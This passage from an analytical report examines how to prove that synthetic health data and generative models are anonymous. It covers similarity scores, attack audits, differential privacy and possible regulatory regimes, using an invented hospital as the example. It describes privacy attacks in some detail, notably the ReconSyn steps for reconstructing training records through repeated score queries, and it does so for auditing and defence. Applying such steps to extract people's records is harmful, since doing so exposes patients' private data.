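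Europe's criteria can mislead a hospital that applies them mechanically. A clerk who only counted unique rows would reject MST's table along with TabDDPM's. The simplified approach is designed to allow some errors of this kind because it is cheaper to run and safer for the people in the data. The rule that one identifiable person makes the whole dataset personal is defensible for the same reason, but under it a hospital may have to apply the GDPR to 9,999 harmless rows until it finds the one that identifies someone.

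A rule that treated a model as personal data because it can output somebody's details would restrict even more, since it would also cover people whose data the model never trained on. For example, a model might guess someone's email address from a common pattern. The weights would contain no record of the address to delete, but the company would still have to deal with a deletion request, because it usually can't tell a guess from a memorized address without training another model.

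People are more likely to notice when the law wrongly restricts harmless data than when it wrongly exempts data that leaks personal information. Researchers complain when they can't get data, but a patient whose record a generative model has copied will probably never find out.

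## Similarity scores, attack audits and differential privacy as evidence

Patients can't complain about copied records they don't know about, so whoever trains the generator has to look for copies before releasing anything. A company that claims anonymity can measure how close its synthetic rows are to real ones, attack its own data and report the result, or train the generator with differential privacy, which provably limits what it reveals. Measuring closeness takes the least work. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) reviewed twelve vendors of synthetic data. Almost all advertised compliance with privacy laws such as the GDPR, and five of the twelve relied on similarity scores without offering differential privacy.

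### Three scores and their pass rules

Similarity scores compare three tables. For the invented hospital, these are the training set of 10,000 patients, the 10,000 synthetic rows and a holdout set of real records from the other 10,000 patients. The distance between two rows is usually the number of categorical columns in which they differ plus the difference between their numerical values. MOSTLY AI, an Austrian vendor, says synthetic rows should be as close as possible to the training records, but no closer than the holdout records. Both groups of real patients come from the same population, so any extra closeness suggests that the generator has copied individuals.

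The identical match share is the percentage of synthetic rows that exactly match a training record. A table passes if this share is no higher than the share of holdout rows that match a training record.

The distance to closest record (DCR) is the distance from a synthetic row to its nearest training record. The tester computes it for all 10,000 synthetic rows and takes the fifth percentile, which is the 500th smallest distance. The table passes if this value is at least as large as the fifth percentile for the holdout rows.

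The nearest-neighbour distance ratio divides a synthetic row's distance to the nearest training record by its distance to the second nearest. A ratio near zero means the row is much closer to one patient than to any other, as a copy of an unusual patient would be. The pass rule again compares fifth percentiles.

### How a table passes with copies in it

Suppose the hospital's generator has nearly copied 100 of its most unusual patients, including the 34-year-old woman with the metabolic disorder, changing only body weight by a kilo in each row. The identical match share counts none of them because no row is identical. The other two scores depend only on the 500th smallest value. The copies take the first 100 places, so that value is the 400th smallest among the 9,900 ordinary rows, which is their 4.04th percentile instead of their fifth.

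The copies have little effect on the result. For example, if the distances of the ordinary rows follow a bell curve with an average of 4.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of the holdout rows follow one with an average of 3.9 and the same standard deviation, the copies lower the synthetic table's fifth percentile from 2.46 to 2.35. The table passes because this is still above the holdout figure of 2.26, and it would still pass with about 180 copies.

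The table passes because its ordinary rows lie slightly farther from the training records than the holdout rows do, which is common. In nine of the eleven generator settings that Scassola and colleagues tested on census data, most training records were closer to a holdout record than to any synthetic row. A generator that reproduces ordinary patients imprecisely can therefore pass the test even if it copies a few unusual patients exactly.

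Ganev and De Cristofaro describe a more extreme case, in which the synthetic table is the holdout set. The distances on both sides of each comparison are then the same, so all three tests pass. In this case, the hospital would be publishing 10,000 real patients' records.

These are constructed examples, but ordinary generators also produce leaky tables that pass the tests. In *The DCR Delusion* (2025), Yao, Krčo and colleagues generated more than 10,000 synthetic datasets by using three older generators on three real datasets. In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic dataset passed all three tests. The team then ran membership attacks on 100 unusual training records in each combination. In most combinations, the AUC reached 0.6 for a substantial share of these records and 0.8 for some. In the one combination where a notable share of the datasets failed (12%), the attacks worked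 just as well on the datasets that passed.

Unusual records are easier to attack, so Yao and colleagues repeated the test for one combination on all 1,000 training records. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54. None of the datasets failed the distance test when it used a different percentile, from zero to the tenth. Tables generated by the diffusion model TabDDPM also all passed. But an attacker with the model's weights identified more than 20% of the members in each of ten trials, without mistaking any of the 200 non-members for members.

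The most exposed person in the older generators' tables was the only one in a census extract whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". Somebody from that country appeared in 92% of CTGAN's synthetic tables when it trained on this record, and in none when it trained without it. Every table passed the similarity check, because the country is one column among fifteen and the rows that contained it weren't the closest to the person's record. An average over many people would have missed this person too, since CTGAN had a memorization gap of only half a point in the income test by Golob and colleagues. For the hospital, a rare diagnosis code could expose the woman in the same way, even if no synthetic row resembled her in any other column.

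### Scores that give records away

The scores are calculated from the real records, so publishing them reveals something about those records. Suppose the drug company's licence lets it upload any table and see its scores. To find out whether the woman was in the training set, the company uploads a synthetic table, notes the share of identical matches, adds her record and uploads the table again. If the number of matches rises, she was in the training set. Ganev and De Cristofaro's version of this attack took two requests and less than a second, and it was always right.

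Their larger attack, ReconSyn, recovers whole records without knowing any in advance. It works as follows:

1. The attacker draws many synthetic tables from the generator and picks out rows that lie far from the crowd, since these may resemble unusual people.
2. The attacker uploads one such row together with 100 copies of a common row whose distance is already known. The resulting score reveals the distance from the unusual row to the nearest training record. A distance of zero means that the row is a real record.
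3. For near misses, the attacker changes one column at a time and checks whether the distance rises or falls, as in the children's game of "warmer" and "colder", until it reaches zero.

The ReconSyn attack recovered between 78% and 100% of the unusual training records across five generators and several datasets. On the smallest census dataset, it still recovered more than 95% of its targets from generators trained with differential privacy at ε = 0.1 and ε = 1, because noise was added during training but not to the similarity scores, which were computed from the real data. It even recovered about 79% of all training records when the generator only picked values at random for each column.

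This attack depends on repeated access to the scores. With a single synthetic table and one set of scores, the researchers recovered 8% to 17% of the unusual records in the smallest dataset, where most of their guesses were wrong, and none in the other datasets. So the neighbour who downloads the hospital's table and reads one score in its documentation learns very little from the score. The hospital could also stop the attack by withholding the scores from the drug company. Ganev and De Cristofaro object that customers would then have to trust the vendor about the test result, but an outside auditor could check the result without passing the scores on.

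Some vendors also delete synthetic rows that are too close to real ones. An attacker who draws enough rows can find the gaps this leaves. If the generator produces every plausible combination of age, weight and diagnosis around one point but never that point itself, a real patient is probably there. The hospital's filter against rows that match a patient has the same flaw.

### The case for the scores

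Vendors knew about some of these problems early on. In *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021), Platzer, who works for MOSTLY AI, and Reutterer for this reason warned against deleting exact matches. They argue that an exact match alone proves nothing, since real datasets contain duplicates and even random guessing eventually produces a real record. YData's *how is diversity preserved while ensuring privacy in synthetic data* also treats a match share above zero as a reason to look more closely rather than as proof of a breach, which seems right.

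Platzer and Reutterer therefore calculate the share of synthetic rows that are closer to a training record than to a holdout record. If it is near 50%, any resemblance to a training patient could equally have occurred with someone whose record the generator never used. With this test, they found that Synthpop's tables were systematically too close to the training data and that real records remained exposed even after they had replaced many of the values at random. But the share is an average, so it can miss a small number of copied records. If 100 of 10,000 synthetic rows are copies of training records and the rest are evenly split, the share is 50.5%, and chance alone typically moves it by half a point.

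The best evidence for the scores is *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2026), by Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues, several of whom work for the vendor Aindo. They either deliberately leaked real records into tables or overtrained generators, then checked which measures detected this. The distance score rose with the leak and closely followed the results of simulated attacks. It also varied less between runs and was much faster, taking about 7 seconds on census data, compared with 163 for one attack. The researchers add that attacks which retrain the generator many times may exceed the means "reasonably likely" to be used under the GDPR.

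These results are compatible with Yao's. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues leaked training records in steps of 20%, and a score based on the fifth percentile will detect when a fifth of the training set appears in the table. They also compared the scores only with attacks that use the synthetic table alone. Yao and colleagues used stronger attacks and looked for leaks that affect a few people. The argument about reasonable means is weaker for a motivated company than for a neighbour. The Vector Institute's *Privacy Potions for Production* also reports that strong membership attacks still work when the attacker knows the training data and settings only approximately.

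A similarity test is therefore useful for detecting copying, but passing it is only weak evidence of safety. GovTech Singapore's *Privacy-preserving Data Synthesis* calls the scores "smoke tests" that quickly catch the worst errors, which is about the right role for them. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) asked thirteen privacy experts to rate eleven statements in three anonymous rounds for *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*. The panel agreed that nobody should report privacy using similarity scores alone.

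Practice has changed slowly. MOSTLY AI still quotes a law firm's assessment that its synthetic data contains no personal data, which is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's position that each case must be judged individually. The company did add differential privacy as an option in November 2024. *Disclosure Risk and Data Utility Metrics for Synthetic and Anonymized Data* (2026), a software package for the statistical language R, still computes all three scores alongside other measures.

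### Attack audits

An attack audit tests what somebody can do with the rows rather than how close they are. The tester states a threat model, runs known attacks and reports the memorization gap.

The tester can also plant canaries, as in the study of synthetic film reviews and news articles. For the hospital, these would be invented patients, each added to the training set or left out on a coin flip. Canaries can also test whether an attacker can infer hidden attributes. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues gave each of 100 real records a random value for the attribute under attack. Nearly all of the apparent success on one common measure of attribute inference disappeared, which means it had come from general patterns in the data.

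Two free toolkits automate much of this work. One of them, TAPAS, trains shadow generators with and without the target's record and draws a synthetic table from each. It counts the rows in each table that share various combinations of the target's attributes, then trains a classifier to predict from these counts whether the target was in the training data. Yao and colleagues used an extended version with 1,000 such generators for each target. It detected the "Holland-Netherlands" person because the number of rows with that country almost perfectly separates tables generated with that person's record from those generated without it.

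Anonymeter needs only the released table, the training records and a holdout set. It has one attack for each risk in the 2014 European opinion. The singling-out attack looks for combinations of values that occur once in the synthetic table and guesses that they also occur once in the real one. The linkability attack splits the columns into two halves and tries to match the halves of a person's record through the nearest synthetic rows. The inference attack fills in a missing attribute from the nearest synthetic row. Anonymeter then corrects for general patterns:

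risk = (success on members − success on non-members) / (maximum success − success on non-members).

This is the memorization gap as a share of the largest gap possible. For TabDDPM's income scores, it comes to about 0.5.

An audit can report little leakage because the attack it uses is weak. In the most extreme test by Plasencia Palacios and colleagues, the released table contained every training record. Anonymeter's linkability attack still measured a risk of only 0.64, out of a maximum of 1, on one census dataset. DOMIAS, a membership attack that compares how densely the synthetic and real records cluster around a target, scored 0.03 on hospital records from Texas, which would indicate almost no risk.

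Strong attacks need a lot of computation and extra data. Those that Scassola and colleagues tested took 1,200 training runs per setting and about 20 to 74 times as much extra data as the training set. The invented hospital has only as many spare patients as training patients. Their alternative, ReMIA, needs two training runs. In its simplest form, the hospital would train one generator on 10,000 patients and a second on the other 10,000, then train a classifier to tell the two synthetic tables apart. It would then use the classifier to predict which generator each real patient's record helped to train. If the predictions are better than chance, the generators have picked up details of particular patients.

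ReMIA detected a risk in 24 of 33 combinations of dataset and generator, while the distance score detected one in only 3. Scassola and colleagues also work for Aindo, so their result is evidence against a score that their own colleagues defend. But ReMIA missed much of what the most computationally demanding attack found when that attack targeted the most unusual record in each dataset, and the attack scored 16 points higher on average. ReMIA also builds two new generators to test a training method, so it doesn't examine the weights that the hospital would license.

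Every audit therefore sets only a lower limit on leakage, and no number of failed attacks can prove that there is none. Pilgram's panel recommends testing all records, not only a preselected vulnerable group. This suits the European standard, which protects every individual, as long as the tester reports the worst results along with the average.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy sets an upper limit. It is a property of the whole process that turns real records into a release, and it holds if adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probability of any result. Let A be the process, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. The process is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

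Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, each output has the same probability with or without the person's data, so the output can't depend on that data. A larger ε allows the probabilities to differ more.

The number δ allows for a small chance that the limit fails. A hospital that published the full record of one randomly chosen patient out of 10,000 would satisfy the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000, because each patient has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposure. A sensible δ is therefore far below one divided by the number of people in the dataset.

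If δ is small enough to ignore, the inequality means that seeing the output can multiply an attacker's prior odds of membership by at most e^ε. The neighbour, who starts at even odds, can become at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) certain that the woman was in the training set. The stranger with a list of residents starts at 1%, so the stranger's maximum is lower.

| ε | Odds multiplied by at most | Highest certainty from even odds | Highest certainty from 1% |
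|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

The same limit applies to error rates, so at ε = 1, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.27% of the members.

Adding random noise makes this possible. Suppose the hospital wants to publish how many women in their thirties in one postcode have the metabolic disorder. The true number is one with the woman's record and zero without it. The hospital adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero, using a scale of 1/ε. At ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, so someone who sees a published figure of 0.8 learns little about whether her record is in the data. The same noise might change a count of 412 men with diabetes in the region to 411 or 414, a difference too small to matter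 to researchers.

At ε = 10 the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.14. Anyone who rounds the published figure to a whole number gets the true count more than 99% of the time, which exposes the woman. But a generator such as MST needs many tables of counts. If it splits ε = 10 evenly among 100 tables, each gets 0.1, and the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 14. This helps to explain why attacks on MST's tables at ε = 10 found almost nothing, although the inequality would allow an attacker to be nearly certain.

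The same ε covers anything the hospital computes from a differentially private result without going back to the real records. If it trains its generator with differential privacy, it can publish a table and license the weights, and the drug company can draw a billion rows, all without weakening the guarantee. Only new uses of the real records, such as retraining the generator every year, add to the total ε. Similarity scores break the guarantee because each one uses the real records again without adding noise.

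### How it compares with the John Smith test

Differential privacy and the EDPB's John Smith footnote both compare a release with a person's data to one without it, but differential privacy is mostly stricter. The EDPB considers one real dataset and a specific inference about one person, whereas the differential privacy inequality must hold for every possible dataset, person and output, even if the attacker knows everyone else's records. It therefore also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no audit can do.

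A release can be differentially private and fail the EDPB's test, or pass the test without being differentially private. As an example of the second case, suppose the hospital publishes the exact size of its training set. The figure is 10,000 with John Smith's record and 9,999 without it, so an output that is certain in one case is impossible in the other, and the release isn't differentially private at any ε. But nobody can infer anything about his health from the total, so it would pass the EDPB's test.

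A process can also be differentially private and still fail the EDPB's test. At ε = 10, the inequality allows a generator to produce the woman's disorder in 99 of 100 tables when she is in the training set and in one of 100 when she isn't. Calling a table "differentially private" therefore means very little without the value of ε.

Differential privacy handles the two sisters better than the leave-one-out test, in which each can hide the other's exposure. Removing both sisters changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^2ε, apart from a small addition for δ, so at ε = 1 the pair has the protection that one person has at ε = 2.

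### Who or what the guarantee protects

The differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one person's data, and developers often choose a smaller unit. If the hospital fine-tunes a language model on discharge letters and protects each letter at ε = 1, a patient with one letter gets ε = 1. A chronically ill woman with twelve letters gets a weaker guarantee, ε = 12, and an attacker's certainty that she was in the data could in principle rise from 50% to 99.9994%. The hospital can avoid this by treating all of a patient's letters as one unit, but it must then add more noise or use fewer letters per patient.

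Differential privacy can't really protect each person as a unit in web text, because nobody knows which pages concern the same person. Google's VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters released in September 2025, instead protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε ≤ 2 and a tiny δ. If someone's address appears in a single sequence, the model can hardly depend on it. If the address appears on 16 websites, the bound for all 16 together rises to ε ≤ 32, which guarantees almost nothing. Models are also more likely to memorize repeated text, so the guarantee is weakest where the risk of extraction is highest. Company secrets raise a similar problem. In a later paper on anonymity claims, Ganev and De Cristofaro note that people outside the field often misunderstand the choice of unit, among other decisions.

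### Large values of ε

Real deployments mostly use an ε between 1 and 20, according to the same paper. The US Census Bureau set it at about 19.6 for the 2020 census population counts that states use to draw electoral districts. At that value, an attacker's odds could in theory grow by a factor of more than 300 million.

Defenders of such values point out that the inequality describes the worst case, in which an attacker knows all the other records and can combine every published number perfectly. To approach the theoretical limit, auditors usually have to attack the model from inside, with a training set of two or three records and one extremely odd target. The results for PrivBayes, a generator that adds noise to a network of linked columns, support this argument. At ε = 10, the strongest attack by Scassola and colleagues scored 51.1 on the most unusual census record, where random guessing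 would score 50. It reached 80.3 only at ε = 1,000.

Pilgram's panel was less willing to accept large values. It agreed that ε is an adequate measure of leakage only when it is close to zero, and that testers should attack differentially private data exactly as they attack any other. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that differential privacy can bring all three European risks low enough for anonymity, but only when developers apply it properly and in suitable contexts. These positions are close. The theorem itself is strong evidence at ε = 1, but at ε = 10 it rules out almost no leakage, so the evidence comes from attacks on that particular method, with all the limits of an audit. Tables with few columns need special care, because the generator divides ε among fewer counts and so adds less noise to each.

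### What it costs

Plasencia Palacios and colleagues included two differentially private generators in their comparison but left both out of their discussion because neither reproduced the real data well enough to be useful. Scassola and colleagues found that every generator without a significant privacy risk produced poor data. Neither result is universal, since the loss of quality depends on the data, the method and ε, but both studies used ordinary datasets of the kind hospitals and statistics offices hold.

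Differential privacy reduces accuracy most for people with unusual records. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 barely affects a count of 412 but overwhelms a count of one, so the process that hides the woman also hides her disorder from researchers. Ganev and De Cristofaro report the same concern about the US census, where noise distorted the counts that small and minority communities depend on for funding. Better engineering couldn't remove this distortion entirely, because a table that reliably showed one patient's disorder would depend on her record more than differential privacy allows.

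DP-SGD is the usual method for neural networks. Ordinary training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each based on a batch of examples. DP-SGD calculates each example's effect on the weights separately, caps it, adds up the capped effects and adds noise to the sum. Calculating the effects one by one makes training considerably slower. Developers also need much larger batches to spread the noise over more examples, so with a fixed amount of computing they have to train a smaller model.

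Google trained the language model VaultGemma from scratch with DP-SGD, and it performed only about as well as models of similar size from five years earlier that had been trained without differential privacy. Google prompted it with 50 tokens from its training documents and detected no memorized continuations. A hospital that wants a generator for discharge letters could start from a stronger public model and apply DP-SGD only while fine-tuning on its patients' letters. The guarantee would then cover those letters but not whatever the public model had already memorized.

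### Catching a faulty implementation

A proof covers the algorithm, but the program may not match it. A common error is to read something from the real data without adding noise, such as the highest age or the list of values that occur in a column. A generator that took its list of countries from the training records could add noise everywhere else and still reveal the "Holland-Netherlands" person. Other errors include capping the effect of a whole batch instead of each record, and generating random numbers badly. Ganev and De Cristofaro warn that even well-checked libraries contain such bugs, which a user would not notice because the output looks just as noisy.

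An audit can expose the error by using the inequality to calculate a lower bound on ε from test results. Suppose a vendor claims ε = 1 with a negligible δ. The hospital runs the leave-one-out test for the woman and gets the earlier result, in which her disorder appears in 40 of 100 tables with her record and one of 100 without it. At ε = 1, the first probability can be at most 2.7 times the second, but the observed ratio is 40. Some of that difference could be chance, but even with a 95% confidence margin for both counts, the true ratio is at least about 5.6, which means that ε is at least 1.7. The hospital can therefore reject the vendor's claim without reading the code.

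Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro audited six public implementations of PATE-GAN, a differentially private generative adversarial network, in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*. All six leaked more than their stated ε allowed, and the researchers found 17 privacy violations in the code, some of them in versions by the method's original developers.

Auditors can find such errors more easily by testing extreme inputs, such as a dataset of identical patients plus one patient aged 120. If the program reads the age range from the data, the error shows at once, whereas an audit on ordinary records would probably miss it. Even if the extreme test finds nothing, a bug may remain in code the test never ran, so the hospital also needs someone to read the code.

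## What regulators could require as proof of anonymity

Neither the GDPR nor HIPAA specifies a test that the hospital's table or generator has to pass. Both leave the hospital to gather evidence and persuade a regulator or a statistician it has hired. Authorities in several countries now describe what that evidence should look like, and the French authority has helped write software that produces some of it.

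### What authorities already ask for

In its draft guidelines, the EDPB expects a controller to document how it anonymised data and tested the result, and to keep those records. The EDPB's opinion on AI models adds an optional list of evidence covering the developer's efforts to collect less personal data, make that data less identifiable, prevent its extraction and resist up-to-date attacks.

French guidance is more specific. Under the method in CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), a developer that trains a model on personal data must always analyse whether the GDPR applies to the model, and in most cases this means attacking the model. CNIL lists warning signs, including rare records, duplicates, overfitting, fine-tuning on personal data and a model designed to produce data like its training data. The invented hospital shows at least two of these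 signs, because its data include a rare patient and its model is a generator. A developer whose model shows none of the signs may still have to test it.

One of CNIL's examples is a hospital that trains a language model on public text and then fine-tunes it on patients' reports. Simple queries to the model extract personal data that came from the public text. If the hospital stops testing there, it must assume that the patients' data is just as easy to extract. To avoid that assumption, it has to try stronger attacks and measure the risk to the patients separately. Under Safe Harbor, a hospital can gain by not looking for unique patients, whereas CNIL's method puts a hospital that doesn't investigate at a disadvantage.

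CNIL has also helped build PANAME, a testing tool, with the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the state's digital regulation experts at PEReN and the research institute Inria. According to CNIL's *PANAME*, the partners started the project because there was no common framework for such tests and researchers' code needed a lot of work before a company could use it. They released the first version on 7 December 2026 (Lausson 2026, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*). It runs membership inference, reconstruction and attribute inference attacks, with or without access to a model's weights. About thirty companies tried it first, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*, and the partners stress that a clean result doesn't rule out leaks.

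Ganev and De Cristofaro explain that Britain's ICO wants the risk of identification to be "sufficiently remote" and uses its motivated intruder test regardless of the technology. The test suits a neighbour who downloads the hospital's table. A drug company with the model's weights and a team of data scientists is a very different intruder, so the hospital would need to run the test again before signing the licence.

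In the United States, HIPAA's Expert Determination already relies on a specialist's judgement. The health department requires no particular degree or licence, and experts usually count how many people share a person's known attributes. Golob and colleagues tested a simplified score of this kind. An expert relying on it would have recommended a rank-swapped table over one from Synthpop (0.089 against 0.148, where lower is safer), even though rank swapping leaked more, with a memorization gap of 13.1 points against Synthpop's 1.6.

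NIST, the US standards institute, published final guidelines on evaluating differential privacy claims, SP 800-226, in March 2025. Under the guidelines, evaluators should check not only ε but also the unit that ε protects, the software and the security of the raw data. NIST's Collaborative Research Cycle tests methods through a contest in which some teams protect data and others attack it. The contest used one dataset and scored attacks only on people in it, so a high attack score could mean that the protection method had memorized those people or only that it had modelled the population well.

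Singapore's data protection commission proposed a guide to synthetic data in 2024 that advises organisations to assess the risk of re-identification before release and manage any remaining risk. South Korea's commission published a guide the same year that also covers safety checks. Neither guide is legally binding.

### What has to happen before training

If a regulator first asks for evidence after the release, the hospital may be unable to produce it. To measure the memorization gap, a tester needs patients from the same population whom the hospital randomly left out of training. The invented hospital has them because it trained on only half of its 20,000 patients. If it had trained on all of them, nobody could create a fair comparison group later, because the next year's patients would differ in other ways.

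The held-out group can be fairly small. If the hospital holds out 1,000 of its 20,000 patients and runs an attack that is right about 70% of the time, it can measure the gap to within about 3 points. That is enough to catch a leak like TabDDPM's 13.5 points, but not one of 1.6 points. The hospital should also keep close relatives on the same side of the split. If one of two sisters with an inherited disorder is in the training set and the other is held out, an attack may succeed on both, and the gap will look smaller than it is.

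Held-out patients can't show much about the woman with the metabolic disorder, because no other patient is like her. Canaries can help, but the hospital must plant them before training. Suppose it invents 100 patients with unusual but plausible records, flips a coin to decide whether to add each one to the training set, and keeps a list of the results. If the hospital claims ε = 1 with a negligible δ, no attack should guess more than about 73 of the 100 flips correctly on average. If that claim were true, an auditor would get 90 or more right in fewer than 1 in 5,000 audits, so a score of 90 would mean the claim was almost certainly false.

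Canaries can also distort the data. The hospital has only one patient with the disorder in her postcode, and adding two invented patients there would make it look like three. The hospital could instead plant the canaries in a second generator, trained the same way, and release the one trained without them. But the audit would then test the training method, not the weights that the drug company receives.

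Deleting the original records also conflicts with the need for later tests. The EDPB says that deleting the records immediately can count in a controller's favour when it has to justify the earlier processing by its legitimate interests. But once the hospital has deleted the records of both members and non-members, it can't measure the gap again. It could keep a sealed sample of each group, perhaps 1,000 patients, and delete the rest. The list of canaries describes no real person, so the hospital can keep it for later tests for as long as the generator is in use.

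These duties therefore have to apply before anyone builds a model. The GDPR already gives European regulators a basis for imposing them, because training on patients' records counts as processing. American law has no equivalent for a hospital that uses its records to create de-identified data, though an ethics board that reviewed the project before training could ask for a held-out group.

### Five regimes for the hospital

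A regulator could ask for proof in at least five ways. The table shows how each would apply to the hospital's published table and its licensed generator.

| Regime | Who tests, and with what access | What it would catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Nobody has to; the hospital signs a statement | Obvious errors, such as names left in the table | A copy of the woman's record | Almost nothing |
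| Documented threat model with published results | The hospital's staff, who have all the records and the model | Widespread memorization, if they choose a suitable attack | Attackers and attacks that the staff left out | Staff time and a few training runs |
| Independent attack audit | An outside specialist, with the weights, training records, held-out patients and list of canaries | Weak tests by the hospital, and risks from the drug company's access | Leaks that no known attack finds | A fee, and up to hundreds of training runs |
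| Mandatory differential privacy with registered parameters | The developer proves the limit, and a reviewer reads the code and the register | Strong dependence on the woman's record, if ε is small | Leaks that a large ε or a badly chosen unit allows | Less accurate data on rare patients |
| Conditional status with periodic retesting | The hospital or an auditor, using records or canaries kept from the start | Leaks that only newer attacks find | Harm before the next test, and copies nobody can recall | Repeated tests and a list of recipients |

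None of these would stop the neighbour from guessing that the 71-year-old man has diabetes, because the guess doesn't depend on his record.

Self-declaration is close to current commercial practice. Zhao and colleagues compared seven synthetic data tools and found outside evaluation of the data for one and a bundled audit of differential privacy for another. They found no verification for two others. A signed statement has some value, because a regulator can punish a company that knew it was false, and it may be enough for simulated data that involves no patients. But the hospital could sign one in good faith for a table generated by TabDDPM.

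A documented threat model would at least make the claim of anonymity testable. Zhao and colleagues propose a minimum standard for research papers that a regulator could borrow almost unchanged. Under it, anyone who claims that synthetic data protects privacy must state the threat, say which risks remain and give at least one piece of evidence, such as a value of ε, an attack test or a breakdown of risk by group. The hospital might write that its table protects against a neighbour who knows a patient's age, sex, postcode and marital status. Anyone could then point out that this claim doesn't cover the drug company.

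The weakness of this regime is selective reporting. The hospital could attack its table with twenty sets of known attributes and publish only the result that shows the least leakage. Registering the plan before training would largely prevent that, as it does in clinical trials. The hospital should also publish only summaries and give the detailed results to the regulator, since a report that the most exposed patient is a woman of 34 with a rare disorder would help the neighbour.

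An independent auditor has less reason to choose a flattering test, although the hospital probably pays for the audit. Zhao and colleagues warn that auditors have wide discretion over what counts as evidence when nobody has standardised the threat model or the conditions for passing. Golob and colleagues want a fixed set of ranked attacks and agreed reporting that includes the average exposure, the memorization gap and the results for each group. Developers would soon tune their generators to pass a fixed set, so auditors should also be free to add attacks that the developers haven't seen.

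If regulators required differential privacy, a register of releases would matter as much as the mathematics. It would record ε, δ, the unit of protection, the software version and every release made from the same records. Suppose the hospital retrains its generator every year with ε = 2. After five years the total could reach ε = 10, and the neighbour's highest possible certainty that the woman was in the data would rise from 88% to 99.995%. Someone would need to see all five filings to notice this increase.

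A regulator that wanted to keep that certainty at or below 75% would have to cap ε at about 1.1 for all releases together. Most current deployments would fail, since they use values between 1 and 20. Golob and colleagues found no clear memorization gap for any of their six differentially private methods, even at ε = 1,000, so such a cap might ban much data that nobody knows how to attack. But they tested only a few attacks, while the theorem covers all attacks. As a workable compromise, the regulator could accept the proof alone when ε is small and also require an audit when it is larger. It would also need to limit δ, because the small chance of failure it allows can fall on the rarest patients.

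Conditional status treats anonymity as something that expires. Some HIPAA experts already put an end date on their certificates. A regulator could let the status last two years, say, and order an earlier test if researchers publish a much better attack. If the status changed, people who had downloaded the table could be holding personal data without knowing it. The hospital would therefore have to register the table's users, as the Czech health system does, and contact them when the status changes.

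It would make sense for regulators to ask for more proof as the hospital gives up more control. While the generator stays private, a documented threat model with the hospital's own tests is probably enough. A public table can't be recalled, so before releasing it the hospital should test it against held-out patients and publish the results. Before the drug company gets the weights, an outsider should attack them with the access the company will have, unless the hospital trained the generator with a small ε.

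### How much leakage is too much

Nobody has turned the European standard of "insignificant" risk or HIPAA's "very small" risk into a test score, and Golob and colleagues write that their measure doesn't yet map onto either law.

A limit on an average is the easiest to set but the least useful to the woman. A limit on confident identifications looks better. Suppose the regulator sets the cut-off at the score that only ten of 10,000 non-members reach, and passes the generator if no more than 20 of the 10,000 members reach it. A generator that leaks nothing puts about ten members above the cut-off and fails only about 2% of the time. One that fully exposes ten patients fails about 41% of the time. A generator that exposes only the woman puts about eleven members above the cut-off and nearly always passes.

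European law protects every individual, so the threshold would also have to apply to each person. A tester can't rely on sampling, since a random sample of 300 members would include the woman only 3% of the time. The hospital could measure counterfactual memorization for all 20,000 patients by training 100 generators on random halves of them. But if it flags every patient whose result would occur by chance one time in a hundred, it will flag about 200 even when nothing leaks. It would then have to retest those 200 with a fresh set of generators, which would leave about two false alarms.

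A rule for individuals could limit how much more likely one person's record makes a damaging output, for example to three times as likely. The woman's case would clearly fail, since her record made a row with her disorder about 40 times as likely, while the man's would pass. Results close to the limit would be harder to judge, because a difference of three tables against one could easily be chance. A regulator would have to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. It seems fair to give it to the patient, since the hospital can always train more generators.

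An audit's result also depends on which attacker it assumes. Golob and colleagues assumed in each experiment that the auditor knew exactly which attributes the attacker had, and they call auditing without that knowledge an open problem. A regulator could reduce the guesswork by publishing a few standard attacker profiles for each sector, such as a neighbour, an employer and an insurer for health data.

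### What the testers get to see

An auditor who measures the memorization gap needs real patients' records, so the test itself creates a privacy risk. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), which recruited companies to try PANAME, states that an extraction test on a model trained on personal data can itself count as processing under the GDPR. CNIL was willing to treat the trials as scientific research, and so as presumably compatible with the data's original purpose. But the companies had to work in a secure environment, limit access, log their work and make no decisions about individuals from the results.

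The auditor doesn't always need the model's weights. CNIL asked the companies whether they could load the model directly, offer an internal interface or supply only precomputed predictions. With precomputed predictions, the hospital would run the generator on records the auditor had selected by number and hand over the scores, so no patient's file would leave the hospital.

The auditor would then have to trust the scores, and a dishonest hospital could produce them with a different model that leaks less. To avoid this suspicion, the hospital could register a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor would check the code on the hospital's machine during the test, and the drug company would check it on delivery. CNIL also asked whether companies could supply shadow models for the stronger attacks and, if not, whether computing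 power or software was the obstacle. A small hospital would probably lack both the computing power and the software.

### When released weights turn out to leak

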